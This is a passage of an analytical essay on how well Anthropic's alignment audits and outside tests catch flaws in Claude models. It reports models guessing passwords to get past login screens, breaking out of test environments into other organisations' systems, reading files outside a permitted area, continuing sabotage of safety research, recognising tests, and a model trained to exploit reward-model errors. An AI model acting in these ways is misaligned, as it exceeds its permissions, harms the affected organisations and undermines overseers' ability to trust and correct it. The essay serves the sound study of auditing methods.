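Suppose a model guesses a password to finish its task, and a perfect judge would score this 4 out of 10. A related judge misses the problem and scores it 8 without the label and 8.1 with it. The test would measure a bias of only 0.1 points, although the judge's score is about 4 points too high. The test may also understate favouritism, because judges can favour similar models even without a label, as Goel and colleagues found.

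Anthropic recognises part of this problem. Opus 4.7 scored about 1,000 conversations for how well Opus 4.8 followed the company's written principles, and Opus 4.8 came first or tied for first on all 15 measures. Anthropic warns that a model may get favourable scores because it reasons the way its grader does. But it does not think the grader's biases explain much of the result, and refers readers to the self-preference test. That test addresses favouritism towards the Claude name, not towards similar reasoning.

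### A fault that every Claude model had

The September card contains a real example of a fault shared by the whole family. Some of the training tasks for Mythos 5.1 showed the model a login screen but gave it no login details. The tasks rewarded the model for getting past the screen anyway, so training encouraged it to guess common passwords.

Anthropic then built a separate test with login screens. All the released Claude models it tested tried to get in without permission in every trial, and Mythos 5.1 took more serious steps in about 20% of them. Anthropic checked its other computer-use training tasks and removed the affected ones from future training runs.

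An audit that mainly compares a new model with its predecessors can easily miss a fault like this, because a habit they all share does not make the new model look worse. In this case, people noticed the problem by reading transcripts. Anthropic adds that model-based classifiers often cannot determine whether an action in these complicated tasks exploits a loophole.

The example does not prove that Claude models fail to flag the habit because they share it, since a classifier from another company might have just as much trouble judging the same transcripts. Anthropic could test this by giving one set of transcripts to Claude, models from other companies and human experts, then checking whether Claude misses more of the violations the experts identify than the other models do.

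### What outside testers found

The assessment of Opus 4.8 included one test judged by models from several companies. The test used Petri, a public version of Anthropic's audit. Meridian Labs, the non-profit that now maintains Petri, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the test on Opus 4.8 and competing models. Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were the investigators, and they were also judges, along with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

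Opus 4.8 scored best among publicly available models on nearly all six measures. The testers found one clear case of seriously concerning behaviour involving safety measures, in which Opus 4.8 followed instructions from another AI system. These results support Anthropic's broad conclusion, with two reservations. Petri used 346 scenarios, about a quarter as many as the internal audit. It also reported the average of the three judges, which reduces a judge's bias towards its own model family but does not remove it. If the Claude judge were three points too lenient towards Claude, the average would still be one point too lenient. Separate results for each judge would show whether this happens.

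The UK AI Security Institute also ran its own tests on an early version of Opus 4.8. It had the model act as a research assistant at an AI company and checked whether the model would undermine safety research.

| Result | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undermined research unprompted | – | 0 cases | – |
| Continued sabotage that the testers had already begun in its name | 0% | 1% | 7% |
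| Told real tasks from synthetic copies | 68% | 79% | 79% |

The institute advised caution because it used few scenarios and the model could recognise the tests. Its results agree with Anthropic's, including the finding that Opus 4.8 recognises simulations. The institute found no serious flaw that the internal audit had missed.

Later in the year, outsiders did find some problems before Anthropic. In one of thousands of trials that a partner ran on Fable 5.1, the model read files outside the area it was supposed to stay in. The partner searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rates the incident as mild because the model changed nothing and did not hide what it had done. But Anthropic had already released Fable 5 without knowing about this behaviour.

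AI developers disclosed more serious cases that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. An outside company had built the tests and mistakenly connected them to the internet.

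That post says Anthropic's own search found the recent incidents, but the September card says external evaluators caught them. Either way, Anthropic's pre-release audits had missed them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, left out some that should have been included. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

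Finding all four known incidents again is a useful but small check. A search that detects each incident with probability *d* finds all four with probability *d*⁴, which is still 5% when *d* is 0.47, so the result is compatible with a search that misses about half of such incidents. The four may also be easier to find than most, because an earlier search had already found three of them.

An outside evaluation helps with this problem only if it covers the behaviour in question. Before Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested how much the model could speed up AI research but did not assess its alignment. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

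OpenAI has published a detailed account of a comparable practice, using GPT-Red to attack its own models. That account covers attacks by outsiders, whereas Anthropic's audit also covers harmful behaviour that nobody requested.

### Planting flaws to test the auditors

None of these audits shows how many flaws it missed. Researchers can measure this by planting a flaw in a model and having auditors look for it without telling them what it is.

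Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). During training, a *reward model* scores a language model's answers, and these scores can contain errors. The researchers trained a model to exploit such errors wherever it could. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because it had learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model also exploited errors that the documents described but that it had never practised exploiting.

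Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data all identified the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. One model and four teams are too few to measure a success rate, but the results suggest that access to a model's internal workings and training data matters a great deal.

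Bricken, Wang and colleagues later gave similar tasks to agents built on Claude, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025).

| Auditor | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams with the training data and internal workings | Find the hidden objective | 3 of 3 teams |
| Human team that could only talk to the model | Find the hidden objective | 0 of 1 team |
| Claude agent, one investigation | Find the hidden objective | 13% of runs |
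| Claude agent that combined many investigations | Find the hidden objective | 42% of runs |
| Claude agent that held many varied conversations | Find planted habits, such as excessive flattery | 7 of 10 habits |

The agent in the last row worked most like the investigators in Anthropic's audits. Its 70% success rate is a rough estimate because seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate of about 35% to 93%. The table also shows how much the success rate depends on the task. An auditor may notice that a model flatters people without discovering why, and a developer who does not know the cause may remove one symptom and leave others.

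These rates may be higher or lower than the rates at which auditors would find natural flaws. Researchers usually make a planted flaw strong enough to show up reliably, and they can describe it in a sentence, which makes it easy to decide whether an auditor has found it. A flaw that arises by accident may appear only in unusual situations or have no simple description. However, it may be easier to find than a planted flaw if the researchers have trained the model to conceal the planted one.

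Anthropic could use the password guessing to make planted flaws more realistic. It knows which training tasks encouraged the habit, so it could train one copy of a model with those tasks and another without them, then see whether the audit can tell which is which. Auditor models from several companies could examine both copies. If the Claude auditors missed the habit and the others found it, that would be direct evidence of a blind spot within the Claude family. If all of them missed it, adding more model auditors would be unlikely to help, and Anthropic would need tests that check the model's actions against fixed rules, or people to read the transcripts.
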